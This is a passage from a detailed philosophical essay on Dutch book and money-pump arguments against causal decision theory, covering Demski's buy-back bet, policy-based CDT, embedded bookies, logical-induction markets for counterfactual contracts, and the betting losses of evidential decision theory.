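Buying is better for the earlier self in both columns, and trading is better for the later self in both rows. So they lose $1, although both would prefer to refuse everything. This differs in an important way from Spencer's example, where the two selves disagree because the later one has seen what the earlier one chose and has updated her credences about the opaque box. The two selves in the buy-back argument have the same credences and desires, and disagree only because one of them is choosing. Calling their disagreement a conflict of interests assumes that the special perspective Ahmed criticises is legitimate.

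The defence does not cover every loss. Spencer points out that in his two-room problem the selves agree about the available sequences. If each box in Room 2 seems equally likely to hold the $100, both selves assign a causal value of $50 to going in and taking a box, and taking the envelope is worth $40. Yet the agent chooses the $35 in Room 1. Similarly, in the opt-out case, on both Monday and Tuesday the buyer assigns a causal value of at least $0.50 to declining to pay and then buying the better box, yet he pays $0.20 to avoid that sequence.

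Gallow's $60 swap is also troublesome for Schwarz. The agent picks one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in a cycle. A predictor puts nothing in the box she will end up with, $100 in the box after it, and a bill for $100 in the third. If x is her credence that she will keep her box, the causal value of keeping it is 100x − 100 and that of switching is 100x − 60. Switching looks $40 better whatever x is, so she pays $60 and ends up with an empty box. In an exchange below Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, he agrees that his theory requires the switch if the predictor can foresee how indecision ends, and he calls the case worrying.

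### Following a policy

If the trouble comes from choosing one step at a time, causal theorists could apply CDT to whole policies, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT. On Tuesday, the buyer does what he would have committed to on Monday if he could have. He compares four policies: paying the fee, buying B1, buying B2 and buying nothing. Buying nothing is certain to leave him $0.20 better off than paying the fee, so he does not pay it and avoids the sure loss.

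He may still lose money on average. If he compares the policies by their causal values on Monday, the prediction is already in the past, and buying one of the boxes still seems worth at least $0.50. He would then plan to buy a box, and he would lose $0.25 on average, more than the fee. Buying nothing would be the best policy only if he evaluated the policies as if from before Sunday, when a commitment could still influence the prediction.

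Being able to choose a whole plan can leave an agent worse off than making the two choices separately. Schwarz gives the agent in Newcomb Insurance a coin whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee. If she makes the choices separately, she can still one-box, bet that the predictor was right and collect $125. If she can choose a whole plan, the only one she can stably settle on is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong. The opaque box is then full only half the time, and she receives $75 on average. Spencer denies that whole plans are options at all. An agent at the door of Room 2 can choose to enter, but she cannot yet choose the envelope.

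Policy-CDT must also specify whose policy counts. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay the fee. The couple share a bank account, beliefs and a decision theory. Under ordinary CDT she pays, and they lose $0.20 as before. It is unclear what policy-CDT should recommend, because no single person makes both choices.

In their main example, an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, with little reason to expect anything unusual later in the week. On Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. Suppose policy-CDT tells her to follow the policy she would have committed to before her first decision. Her first decision is Thursday's, and a commitment made before it would have influenced the scan, so policy-CDT tells her to one-box on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would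 be Saturday's, after the scan, and policy-CDT would tell her to two-box. Few causal theorists will want the right number of boxes to depend on whether she earlier faced a choice about a peppermint. In McClennen's terms, policy-CDT violates separability, the condition that what an agent should do in a situation does not depend on which decisions she faced before it.

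## When the bookie's offer changes what is bet on

An agent can resist the bookie with resolutions or policies, but a critic can also question whether the bookie could exist as described. Demski adds him to an existing decision and assumes that the decision stays the same. A real bookie would be part of the agent's surroundings, and his offers might affect what she does. In a 2021 comment on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Bunthut found the Dutch book against CDT less decisive because of "embedding problems with the trader". The trader here is the bookie, and an embedded agent is one that is part of the world it reasons about.

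Bunthut's one-sentence remark does not spell out the problems, so what follows is a reconstruction. A bookie inside the world can cause his own Dutch book to fail in at least three ways. His bet may give the agent a reason to act differently, his offer may be evidence about what she will do, and he may know things that she doesn't. Even if he avoids all three, settling the bets is a separate difficulty.

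### Bets that give the agent a reason to act

An agent who bets on her own act can often win the bet by acting accordingly. Diffractor (Alex Appel) raised this point against the recipe in *Dutch-Booking CDT*. In the cosmic-ray case, the prize of 12 made the agent go right on purpose, so going right was no longer a sign of a ray and the bookie had no gap to exploit.

Demski's revised bet, which the bookie sells before the choice and buys back during it, has a prize of 2. This is less than the 10 units the agent would lose by going right, so the agent still prefers to go left, and going right is still a sign of a ray.

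This reply works for many other decisions. A side bet can change which act is best only by favouring another act by more than the best act's margin over it. In the small Newcomb problem, the margin is the $1 in the small box. A $2 prize for one-boxing would make a follower of CDT one-box, but a 50-cent prize would not. If the payments were cut to a thousandth, as Demski suggests, the agent in his Newcomb bet would pay 0.2 cents for B and sell it for 0.1 cents. She would still be certain to lose money, and a certain loss of any size is enough for a Dutch book.

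The reply weakens as the acts approach a tie. If one act is worth only a cent more than the other, the bookie must keep his stakes below a cent, and if the acts are exactly tied, any prize can change the choice. Demski himself makes an exception for exact ties. Another commenter pointed out that decisions need not change continuously with utilities, so a tiny payment could greatly change the probability of an act. The commenter still thought that small stakes would often be good enough.

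Demski's argument is hardest to escape when CDT ranks two acts as equal. An agent can then finish deliberating and still be unsure what she will do, like the buyer who is divided between B1 and B2. Even a small bet can upset that tie, but the bookie can design his bet to preserve it. If the buyer buys B1, the bet pays him $0.50 minus his gain from the boxes. While he holds the bet, buying B1 is therefore worth exactly $0.50 to him, whatever the box contains. Buying B2 is also worth $0.50 as long as he thinks he is equally likely to buy either box. Leaning towards one box would make the other look better, so he would return to an even division.

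A bookie who misjudged this balance by a cent would change a deliberating buyer's credences by less than one percentage point. But the same error would determine which box a buyer took if he simply chose whichever looked better at his current credences.

The cosmic-ray example has a further difficulty, because the ray overrides the agent's choice, much as the random device did in Mennen's objection. If the ray strikes before the agent has sold the bet, the agent goes right while still holding the bet and collects 2 units. A one-in-a-million chance of this is worth 2 millionths of a unit on average, more than the 0.9 millionths the agent otherwise loses.

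One commenter on Demski's 2020 argument suggested a repair within CDT, using the example of a seizure that makes someone press a button. On this proposal, the agent's act is the output of its decision process, and the seizure is a chance event in its environment. If we treat the ray the same way, *choosing* the right path is no evidence of being struck afterwards, so the causal and evidential values of that choice agree and the bookie has nothing to exploit.

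### Offers that are evidence about the act

Small stakes reduce the agent's motive to change her act, but an offer can also change her beliefs about what she will do. Suppose the bookie approaches only people who usually take both boxes, and the agent learns this after buying B. This gives her more evidence that she will take both boxes, but no new reason to do so.

A commenter on Demski's 2020 argument raised the related worry that buying B might change the agent's later preferences, and with them her probabilities. Perhaps she should therefore value B using the probability that the act would have if she bought B. She might then no longer want to sell. The commenter suspected that the argument therefore limits how far causal and evidential expectations can differ, but doesn't show that they must be equal. Demski replied that he was assuming the agent does not expect buying B to influence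 her later decision, and that this seemed plausible for small enough payments.

Neither of them worked through an example. The small Newcomb problem can supply one, although the figures that follow are not theirs. The agent begins with a credence of 1/2 in one-boxing. She pays $2 for B, which pays $6 minus her takings from the boxes if she two-boxes. After the sale, her credence in one-boxing falls to 0.2. Because the predictor is perfect, her credence that the big box is full falls to 0.2 as well. The causal value of two-boxing is now

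1 + 10 × 0.2 = $3,

but the figure in the contract is still 6. If she two-boxes, she expects B to pay 6 − 3 = $3. When the bookie offers her $1 for it, CDT gives her options these values:

| | B kept | B sold for $1 |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $2 | $3 |
| Two-boxing | $6 | $4 |

She two-boxes and keeps B. The big box is empty, so she receives $1 from the boxes and $5 from B. She paid $2, so she ends up with $4, compared with $1 if she had never met the bookie, and he has lost $3.

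Cutting every payment to a thousandth of its size would not have helped the bookie, because B would still be worth three times what he offered for it. A smaller shift in her credence would also be enough. If her credence in one-boxing falls below 0.4, B is worth more than $1 to her if she two-boxes, so she keeps it.

The bookie could have been more careful, however. Demski's contract uses the act's exact causal value, but the bookie can write any figure above the evidential value (here $1) and no higher than the causal value the act will have when she chooses. Suppose he writes $2 instead of $6. If she two-boxes, B now pays her $1 when the big box is empty and costs her $9 when it is full. Before the choice, she expects to win that dollar if she two-boxes, so B is worth 50 cents to her, and he sells it for 40 cents.

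Her credence in one-boxing then falls to 0.2, as before. If she two-boxes and keeps B, its causal value is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −$1.

She gladly sells it back for 20 cents and has lost 20 cents. With this contract, the bookie profits unless her credence in one-boxing falls below 0.08.

So the commenter's suspicion is partly right. If offers shift the agent's credences, the bookie has to leave a margin for error, which reduces his profit and may make small gaps unsafe to bet on. But he can still exploit large gaps if he knows roughly how much his offer will shift her credences. In this example, a cautious bookie fails only if she becomes almost certain that she will two-box, and by then the causal and evidential values of two-boxing are close.

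### What the bookie knows and the agent doesn't

If the bookie could foresee how his offer would affect the agent but the agent could not, he would be using inside knowledge. That would void the Dutch book, because his profit would be guaranteed only given information the agent lacks. The seller in the Adversarial Offer seems to have inside knowledge too, since she predicts which box the buyer will take. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer this with the outside predictor, who gives the seller boxes that are already closed, so that she still expects to profit from the sale even though she knows no more about their contents than the buyer does.

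A causal theorist may object that this only moves the inside knowledge from the seller to the predictor. Suppose a bookie who knows nothing about horses sells bets chosen by an informed friend. His ignorance wouldn't make the bets fair, but a customer who knew about the friend would treat the choice of bets as evidence about the race and turn them down. Under CDT the customer can use this evidence because he has it before he chooses. The buyer of the boxes also knows how the predictor works, but his evidence that a particular box is empty comes from his own decision to buy it, and under CDT he must ignore that evidence while he is deciding. The outside predictor therefore gives a fair test of the point in dispute.

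Demski has observed that the distinction between exploiting an agent's mistakes and using inside knowledge is less clear for embedded agents, whose computing power is limited. Suppose an agent has measured two sides of a right triangle but has not calculated the third, while a bookie has. One could say that the bookie is exploiting a flaw in the agent's reasoning, since the agent already has all the information it needs, or that he has inside knowledge, since he has finished a calculation that the agent has not. In his 2020 argument, Demski calls it unfair for a bookie who knows every logical fact to take money from an agent who does not.

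Demski suggests that if there is no principled line, agents can learn to avoid logical mistakes as they learn to avoid empirical ones. An agent could then be expected only to limit its total losses by learning from Dutch books, not to avoid every one. A commenter replied that an agent who can't do the calculation can still assign probabilities to the possible lengths, and that anyone who keeps losing to the same bookie can infer that the bookie knows more and stop betting with him. Demski agreed. He thinks the only difference between bookies we learn to avoid and bookies we refuse at the outset is that we already knew enough to refuse the latter.

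This bears on the seller who has the buyer's source code. The buyer may have the code too, but he can't finish working out what he will choose before he chooses, whereas the seller has already run the program. As with the triangle, it is unclear whether the seller has inside knowledge or has only calculated faster. The commenter's advice to stop betting with someone who keeps winning would protect the buyer in either case, but he can't take it if he follows CDT. He already believes the seller is right three times out of four. A long run of empty boxes would only confirm that belief, and at least one of the next two boxes would still look worth buying.

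Demski's own bookie is less open to the charge of inside knowledge, since he needs only the act's probability and its two expected values, which the agent also knows. A real bookie would still have to find out these numbers. If he asked the agent how likely she was to two-box, the question might prompt her to decide, which would immediately make her answer out of date.

### Whether the values of bets add up

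Doubts about what happens when a bookie combines bets are older than the dispute about CDT. One objection is that the values of bets need not add up, so an agent may be willing to accept each of several bets on its own but not all of them together. Armendt finds this objection in a 1978 paper by Henry Kyburg and notes that it is prominent in Frederic Schick's *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986).

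In the horse race, an agent who finds each of the three trades acceptable need not make all of them, because she can see that together they lose her 20 cents. Once she has made two of them, she may value the third differently. This objection threatens the Dutch book theorem for only one of the three axioms of probability that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, the one about adding the probabilities of incompatible propositions. A bookie can exploit violations of the other two, a negative credence or a credence below 1 in a logical truth, with a single bet.

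Schick's objection and the embedding problem both cast doubt on whether a bet keeps its value once the bookie has added it to everything else. Schick's objection is that the agent may want a bet more or less because she already holds another, even if nothing the bookie does affects the race. In the embedding problem, the book can fail because an offer has changed the probabilities, even if the agent values a set of bets at exactly the sum of their separate values.

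Schick's objection has little force against the second trade in the buy-back argument. By then the agent is comparing complete options, each including an act and whatever bet she will hold, and CDT ranks selling B above keeping it for every act. The objection bears more on the first trade, where she prices B without considering the offer to buy it back. If she could accept or refuse the two trades as a package, she would see a certain loss of $1 and refuse, but a bookie who returns after a refusal denies her that choice.

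Armendt thinks the Dutch book argument is more valuable than most of its critics suppose, though he does not aim to show that everyone must accept its conclusion.

### How harmless is the idealised bookie?

Demski compares his bookie, who can make offers without changing anything else, to the magical genies in money-pump arguments, who can exchange any item for any other. In his view, someone who accepts Dutch book arguments in general but rejects this one needs a rule that forbids the scenario. He sees no principle of causality or rationality that the scenario violates, and he thinks forbidding it just to save CDT would be arbitrary.

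The commenter who had asked about the effect of buying B wasn't satisfied, because B pays out only if the agent performs a certain act. This makes the argument more "recursive" than an ordinary Dutch book, and the commenter wanted Demski to model that recursion explicitly. Demski replied that ordinary Dutch book arguments include no assumption about whether the agent can influence what she bets on. A voter, for example, can bet on a presidential election. If Dutch books apply to her bet, he thinks his own case is no stranger.

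The voter's case is a weaker example than Demski needs, because a bet on who wins the election, like a bet on a horse race, has little effect on the result. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so the bet barely affects the winner's chances even if it changes how she votes. A bet on her own vote is different, because she controls how she votes.

Demski also reports an argument he has heard from philosophers. Suppose an imp sits on your shoulder, watches you without influencing you, and forms credences about what you will do. Ordinary Dutch book arguments apply to the imp, so, the argument goes, they should apply to you too. The commenter answered that the imp never has to decide on the act, so it never reaches the stage at which the agent sells B back. Demski accepted this but added that the imp would still make the same predictions as EDT. The imp is a good reason to think that somebody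 can have credences about your acts, but it is a poor guide to whether the bookie's offers affect the agent. You never hear about the imp's bets, whereas Demski's agent has to hear the offers.

Demski concedes that his reply is not fully convincing, and that different laws of probability might govern acts we can influence, though he doesn't know what those laws would be. Levi's thesis that a deliberating agent has no credences about her options could be one such law. Demski attributes another to his colleague Scott Garrabrant, who holds that probabilities are suited to things causally separate from us, and that we need a different concept for the consequences of our acts. Bunthut has a related doubt, that the boundary between an agent and its environment may be only an approximation to something else, in which case there may be no exact theory of counterfactuals for embedded agents.

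Demski called Bunthut's position sensible and did not insist that the Dutch book should be very compelling by itself. He objects to such proposals because ordinary probabilistic reasoning, suitably generalised, seems able to do everything we need without questioning so many assumptions. This is a reason to keep using probabilities for one's own acts, but it doesn't show that offers don't change those probabilities.

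The idealised bookie is less harmless in Demski's argument than at a racecourse. People can bet on Red without the horse or its jockey knowing, so a real bet can leave Red's chances almost unchanged. But an agent can't buy a bet on her own act without knowing about it. Small stakes weaken her motive to act differently, but the offer may still remind her that she has a decision to make, and making that decision could close the gap that the bookie meant to exploit.

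However, Demski needs only a possible case in which CDT recommends the losing trades. An agent can hear an offer and remain as unsure as she was without contradiction, and the buyer divided between B1 and B2 has a reason to stay divided. If an offer does change an agent's uncertainty a little, a cautious bookie can allow for the change. The embedding problem therefore limits which agents Demski's bookie can exploit, but it does not explain why those who remain exploitable should value the same bet so differently before and during a choice.

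It helps even less against the Adversarial Offer, where whether to buy a box is the decision problem itself, not a side bet added to another one. The seller doesn't need the buyer's credences to stay as they were before he met her. Whatever he believes after hearing her offer, he must give at least one box a 50% or greater chance of containing $3, so CDT still tells him to buy.

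## Traders inside a market, and bets that are never settled

A bookie must also be able to settle the bets, and every bookie discussed so far could. The seller of the boxes hands over the contents of the chosen box. Demski's bet B is void unless the agent does a, and if she does a, everyone can see what she receives. But CDT also assigns values to acts the agent does not perform. If she takes only the big box and finds $10, there is no recorded result to settle a bet on what two-boxing would have paid her.

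Looking in the boxes does not settle the bet, because people can agree about every observable fact and still disagree about who won. A causal theorist would point to the $1 still in the small box and conclude that two-boxing would have paid $11. A critic who follows logical connections instead of physical ones would answer that the predictor would have foreseen two-boxing and left the big box empty, so two-boxing would have paid $1.

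Some bets with no fixed settlement date are less troublesome. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, give the example of Bob's mortality. A bet that Bob will die can pay $1 when he dies. A bet that he is immortal can pay $1 immediately, on condition that the holder returns it if Bob dies. Bob's death would show which side was right in either case, but no event would do this for the bet on two-boxing.

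In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers such bets in a market, where the bookie is one trader among many and the holder of a bet can sell it without waiting for a result.

### Credences as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the market as part of a theory of belief for reasoners with limited computing power. Such a reasoner may be unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 because it has not finished the calculation. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the reasoner must be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that sells, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a 7 is then sure to lose 90 cents. No reasoner with limited computing power can avoid every loss of this kind.

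Logical induction sets a weaker requirement. For every sentence there is a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts its credence in each sentence as the price of that share, and must buy or sell at that price, much as the agent in the horse race did. A separate process slowly publishes theorems. A trader is a strategy that takes the history of prices and produces orders to buy and sell, and whose computing time grows only moderately from day to day.

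A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem is published, each 50-cent share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day from then on. If the reasoner instead raised its price to $1 after a few losses, the trader's total gain would stop growing. The reasoner may therefore lose some money while it learns, but it must not keep losing to the same strategy indefinitely. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as a weakened ban on Dutch books and prove that a computable pricing procedure can satisfy it, although theirs is too inefficient to be practical.

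Traders can profit even from sentences that no proof will ever decide. Suppose the process has proved "A or B" but can prove neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, which costs $5. At least one of the sentences is true, so the shares together are worth at least $10, and the trader's profit counts as at least $5 although neither share ever pays out. A trader can also profit by reselling. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60, and gain 20 cents per share each time. Garrabrant and colleagues use this idea to prove that the price of every sentence converges to a limit, whether or not the sentence is ever decided.

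### Two hypotheses about the small Newcomb problem

Demski imagines an agent that plays the small Newcomb problem repeatedly and takes its expectations from such a market. Each round has one contract on what one-boxing would pay and another on what two-boxing would pay. The agent chooses the act that looks better, including the value of anything it might learn for later rounds. Under his weak rule for counterfactuals, once the agent has acted, the price of the contract on that act must move to what the act actually paid.

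Two traders disagree about these contracts. If p is the market's probability that the agent will one-box, the physical trader values one-boxing at 10p and two-boxing at 1 + 10p, as CDT does. The other trader follows the logical connections and values one-boxing at 10 and two-boxing at 1.

When the agent is almost certain to two-box, the traders disagree only about one-boxing, which the agent doesn't do, so the round gives the market no information. A round can be more informative if the agent has some reason to experiment with one-boxing. The two acts may then look about equally good overall, so p is close to 1/2. In such a round the rival seems certain to win, because its value for whichever act the agent chooses will be correct.

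Suppose the physical trader dominates the market, so the opening prices are $5 for the one-boxing contract and $6 for the two-boxing contract. The rival buys the one-boxing contract and sells the two-boxing contract. If the agent one-boxes and finds $10, the price of the one-boxing contract moves to $10 and the rival gains $5. But the physical trader infers that the big box was full and that two-boxing would have paid $11. The two-boxing contract moves to $11, and the rival, who sold it for $6, is down $5 on it.

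If the agent two-boxes, it receives $1. The second contract falls from $6 to $1, so the rival gains $5. The physical trader infers that the big box was empty, so the first contract falls from $5 to $0 and the rival loses $5. Demski gives the prices of $10 and $11 after one-boxing. The opening trades, the two-boxing case and the totals are calculated here from his formulas.

| | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
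|---|---|---|
| Contract on one-boxing, bought at $5 | moves to $10: +$5 | moves to $0: −$5 |
| Contract on two-boxing, sold at $6 | moves to $11: −$5 | moves to $1: +$5 |
| Rival's total | $0 | $0 |

The result does not depend on p. The physical trader always prices two-boxing exactly $1 above one-boxing, before and after the act, so a trader who buys one contract and sells the other gains nothing when the prices move. If the rival had bought only the contract on one-boxing, it would have gained or lost $5 with equal probability. To profit from that contract on average, it would have to predict the agent's act better than the market does, and knowing how the predictor responds to acts does not help with that.

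Demski finds this behaviour pathological. The agent may see one-boxing pay $10 and two-boxing pay $1 round after round, and still believe each time it one-boxes that two-boxing would have paid $11. His colleague Sam once defended such an agent on the grounds that it one-boxes only as an experiment, so it may suppose that the predictor rewards experiments and would have left the box empty if it had one-boxed for the money. Demski accepts that no agent could learn the truth in a world like that, but he doubts that this justifies a learning method that lets the physical hypothesis dominate forever in the ordinary Newcomb problem.

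### Bets that are refunded

The rival does much better if the contracts are conditional bets, which are refunded if their condition fails. Suppose the market prices a bet on the agent's payoff *if it one-boxes* at $5 and a bet on its payoff *if it two-boxes* at $6. The rival again buys the first and sells the second.

| | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Bet conditional on one-boxing, bought at $5 | pays $10: +$5 | refunded: $0 |
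| Bet conditional on two-boxing, sold at $6 | refunded: $0 | pays $1: +$5 |
| Rival's total | +$5 | +$5 |

The rival now gains $5 whatever the agent does, and it can repeat the trade in every such round. A market that satisfies the criterion must therefore stop offering these prices, and the rival's trades push them towards $10 and $1, the values that EDT assigns. Trading on CDT's expectations loses money if the market refunds bets on acts the agent did not do, but not if the market values those bets by what the physical trader believes afterwards.

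This does not undermine the buy-back argument, because B is itself a conditional bet, and the agent prices it before the choice exactly as the rival would recommend.

An agent can hold both sets of prices at once. Suppose it prices the conditional bets at $10 and $1 and the counterfactual contracts at $5 and $6. A trader might buy the counterfactual contract on one-boxing for $5 and sell the corresponding conditional bet for $10. If the agent one-boxes, both are worth $10 and the trader gains $5. If the agent two-boxes, the counterfactual contract is worth $0 and the trader refunds the conditional bet, so the trader loses $5. If p is 1/2, the trader breaks even on average.

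Demski's bookie can still take money from this agent because the agent's counterfactual expectations guide its choices, including the choice to sell B back. The market example shows that the agent may never learn to refuse this trade, because the counterfactual contracts can keep their prices however often the bookie wins. The bookie takes the agent's own money, whereas a trader who wins only gains influence over the agent's beliefs.

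Demski would like the agent to base its choices on something like conditional bets, but the usual way of building them does not suit him. To bet on A given B at a price of q, one can buy a share of "A and B" together with q shares of "not B". This package pays $1 if both are true, returns the price q if B is false, and pays nothing if B is true without A. It costs P(A and B) + q × P(not B). Setting this equal to q gives

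q = P(A and B) / P(B),

which is the ordinary conditional probability. A package built this way loses its value as soon as someone proves that B rules out A, and that sensitivity to proofs causes the trouble in the Troll Bridge problem. Demski therefore wants a sealed contract that pays or refunds as before, but whose parts nobody can trade separately. He thinks somebody may once have worked out something similar for logical induction, but he and two colleagues could not quickly reconstruct it. In discussion he conceded that his proposal sounded like "a huge hack".

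The agent also cannot learn anything from these bets about an act it never does, since every bet on that act is refunded. Demski expects that the agent would still need some rule that keeps the probability of each act above zero.

### "After the world" and "outside the world"

Bunthut, whose doubts about embedded bookies prompted this exchange, asked why the agent's beliefs *after* one-boxing should determine the payoff of a contract on two-boxing. Demski answered that a share in this market essentially pays whatever its holder can sell it for. The same is true of a share in a mathematical sentence that no proof will decide.

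Bunthut replied that a resale price may not be well defined when traders disagree permanently. After the agent has one-boxed, the physical trader values the contract on two-boxing at $11 and the rival values it at $1. If they can trade only with each other, the physical trader can sell the contract for no more than $1, and the rival can buy it for no less than $11. The physical trader bought at $6 and the rival sold at $6, so each would lose $5 by closing its position.

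If a market maker sets the price, any figure between $1 and $11 seems compatible with what the two traders believe. The rival's profit depends only on that price. At $11 the rival breaks even over the two contracts, as in Demski's example. If the price stays at $6, the rival keeps the $5 it made on one-boxing, and at $1 it makes $10.

Bunthut suspected that many arguments about markets make a more general mistake by using "after the world" as a substitute for "outside the world". They assume that everything will one day be finished, and that one can then look back and work out who was right. For example, the usual argument that ideal markets have no bubbles assumes that an asset's true value eventually comes out, and that whoever holds it then takes the loss. Nobody wants to be that person, so traders sell earlier, and those who foresee this sell earlier still.

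An idealised bookie stands outside the situation he bets on, so his offers don't affect it and he can see every result. A trader inside the world lacks that position. He never reaches a day when all the facts are known, although settling bets on such a day would seem to restore the bookie's position. Even then, a contract on an act that wasn't done might remain unsettled, since the parties to the Newcomb bet already agree about everything that happened.

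Demski's reply does not require a final day on which shares are settled. We can imagine that every share pays out overnight at the next day's price, and that traders who want to keep a position buy it back in the morning. They can always afford to, because the payout equals the price. The market maker sets the price so that buy and sell orders balance. If the physical trader dominates the market, that price will be close to $11 after one-boxing.

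This answers the demand for a last day, but it makes each day's payout depend on the market's beliefs the next day. If the physical hypothesis is dominant tomorrow, a bet against it loses tomorrow, which helps it stay dominant. A critic of CDT can fairly object that the hypothesis is helping to determine the payouts of the bets that test it. The causal theorist can reply that if the market valued the contract at $1, as the rival proposes, the rival would determine those payouts instead.

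Bunthut suggested that the price of a contract on an act not done might stay where it was, in which case the rival would keep its winnings on the act that was done. Demski saw no reason for it to stay, because the physical trader thinks it has learned something about the big box and adjusts its orders. Bunthut then described traders who buy a fixed number of shares at prices below their own valuation and sell a fixed number at prices above it. Between $1 and $11, the orders of two such traders balance at every price, so the price need not move. Logical induction requires each trader's orders to be a continuous function of prices, but this allows them to stay constant over a wide range.

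Bunthut admitted that the example stops working once other kinds of trader join the market. The example also raises a question about what the market measures. A trader's starting wealth is supposed to represent the reasoner's confidence in a hypothesis. If two traders with the same beliefs can affect the price differently because one trades more aggressively, then some of that confidence is in a style of trading, and it is hard to say what that means as a belief.

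### Profits in worlds that may not exist

The idea of overnight payment at market prices is Demski's. Garrabrant and colleagues instead define exploitation in terms of the value of a trader's holdings in every "world" that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A world is an assignment of truth or falsehood to every sentence.

The difference matters for the rival, as we can see from a calculation that neither source makes. Suppose the market's axioms require only that one-boxing would pay either $0 or $10, that two-boxing would pay either $1 or $11, and that the act the agent does would pay what it did pay. After the agent one-boxes, the rival has gained $5 on the first contract. On the second, it has lost $5 in worlds where two-boxing would have paid $11 and gained $5 in worlds where it would have paid $1, so its total is $0 or $10. After the agent two-boxes, the total is again $0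 in some worlds and $10 in others.

Since nothing ever rules out the favourable worlds, the rival can trade in every round without risking more than a fixed sum, and its possible worth grows by $10 each time. It therefore exploits the market by the strict definition, even if the contracts on acts not done never pay it anything.

The market can avoid being exploited by giving the rival's view a tiny weight. Suppose it prices the contract on the act not done one cent closer to the rival's figure, at $10.99 after one-boxing and $0.01 after two-boxing. With p at 1/2, the opening prices become the averages, $5.005 and $5.995. In the worlds least favourable to it, the rival now loses a cent in every round, and these losses grow without limit. It therefore no longer exploits the market, although the prices are almost exactly those of CDT. The rival's view wins under the strict definition, but the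 physical hypothesis needs almost no adjustment.

Demski prefers to count only the wealth a trader has at market prices. He is convinced that a reasoner should avoid actually losing unlimited money, but not that it should worry about losing it in some hypothetical world. He says he has an unpublished proof that the two standards are equivalent for the original algorithm and for a larger class of reasonable markets.

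Both standards also depend on giving traders generous credit. If the process has proved "A or B", a trader who would receive $10 if A is true and $2 if B is true may spend $2 at once, because at least one of the bets must win. Demski compares this to a bookie who lets a gambler bet without putting money down because the gambler is "good for it". He admits that a market maker who expected real payment should not extend this credit, since the bets might never pay out. The rule is meant to let traders correct inconsistent prices. Bunthut objects that the market maker would also go bankrupt if the logic behind the theorems turned out to be inconsistent.

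Logical inductors have been proved to exist, and their prices have been proved to converge. What happens to the two hypotheses is still a conjecture. Demski listed as open questions whether the rival has some profitable strategy, whether it steadily loses money or breaks even, and whether the physical hypothesis grows stronger or merely survives. He told Bunthut that he had tried and failed to show that the physical hypothesis would not persist, and had never tried to prove that it would. The totals of $0 above cover only one simple pair of trades, while a market contains every strategy that a trader can compute efficiently.

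### Settling bets by a game, or by results

Later work confirms that there is no general way to settle bets by waiting. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that for sufficiently complex mathematical sentences, no computable rule can give each sentence a daily value that tends to $1 if the sentence is true and $0 if it is false. Their example is the false sentence that some number is at least as large as every number. Suppose on day t we check only the numbers up to t. The number t is at least as large as all of them, so the sentence passes the test every day, and an asset valued by this test would stay at $1 forever.

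They propose to settle such bets with a game. Someone who holds a share in "some number has property F" can choose a finite list of numbers and exchange her share for one in the claim that a number on the list has F. For a claim about every number, her opponent chooses the list. After finitely many moves, the players are left with a claim that can be checked by calculation or by an observation on a fixed date. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that prices in a market for these games converge, and that the price of a sentence tends to $1 if some computable strategy for defending it beats every computable opponent. They have no comparable result for sentences where neither side has such a strategy.

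The game removes the need for a last day only because it ends in something the players can check. A contract on what two-boxing would have paid has no such endpoint. It is closer to another of the paper's examples, the claim that Bob committed some past crime. We may never observe anything that reveals whether he did, but the claim is connected with others we can test, such as whether office supplies go missing after someone hires him. The paper leaves bets on such claims as a more ambitious problem. A market for them would need rules for which unobservable claims to recognise and how to judge the bets, and the Newcomb traders already disagree about how to judge theirs.

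One commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* asked why an agent should care that a trader could exploit its beliefs if nobody can make the trades in the agent's actual environment. The commenter thought standards for belief should come from standards for successful action. Demski agreed that this was a weakness and said he would welcome a formal link to more practical criteria. He still gave weight to the fact that Dutch book reasoning keeps yielding principles that look attractive for other reasons.

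*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard of rationality based on reward. It applies to agents who face decision problems repeatedly, including bets on the digits of π and games against other agents. Roughly, a rational agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose predictions of high reward turn out to be correct.

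In the repeated Newcomb problem, a hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and predicts a reward of $10 would be right at every test, provided that the predictor foresees the tests too. If the agent tested a hypothesis that recommends two-boxing and predicts $6, it would receive $1. The agent would presumably learn to one-box, and it would never have to settle a bet about an act it had not done. A causal theorist would agree about what each act pays when an agent does it, but would answer that in each round the agent would have received $1 more by taking both boxes. A standard based only on rewards received cannot test that claim.

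## Betting losses of evidential decision theory

Followers of EDT finish ahead in Newcomb's problem and in the Adversarial Offer, but they lose money in some other betting problems. Causal theorists have used these losses to argue that if losing money discredits a decision theory, it discredits EDT too.

### Backing the weaker team

*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) describes a bettor, Mary, who follows EDT. She bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox and is convinced that the Yankees will win 90 per cent of them. Before each game she must choose exactly one of two bets.

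| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Back the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Back the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

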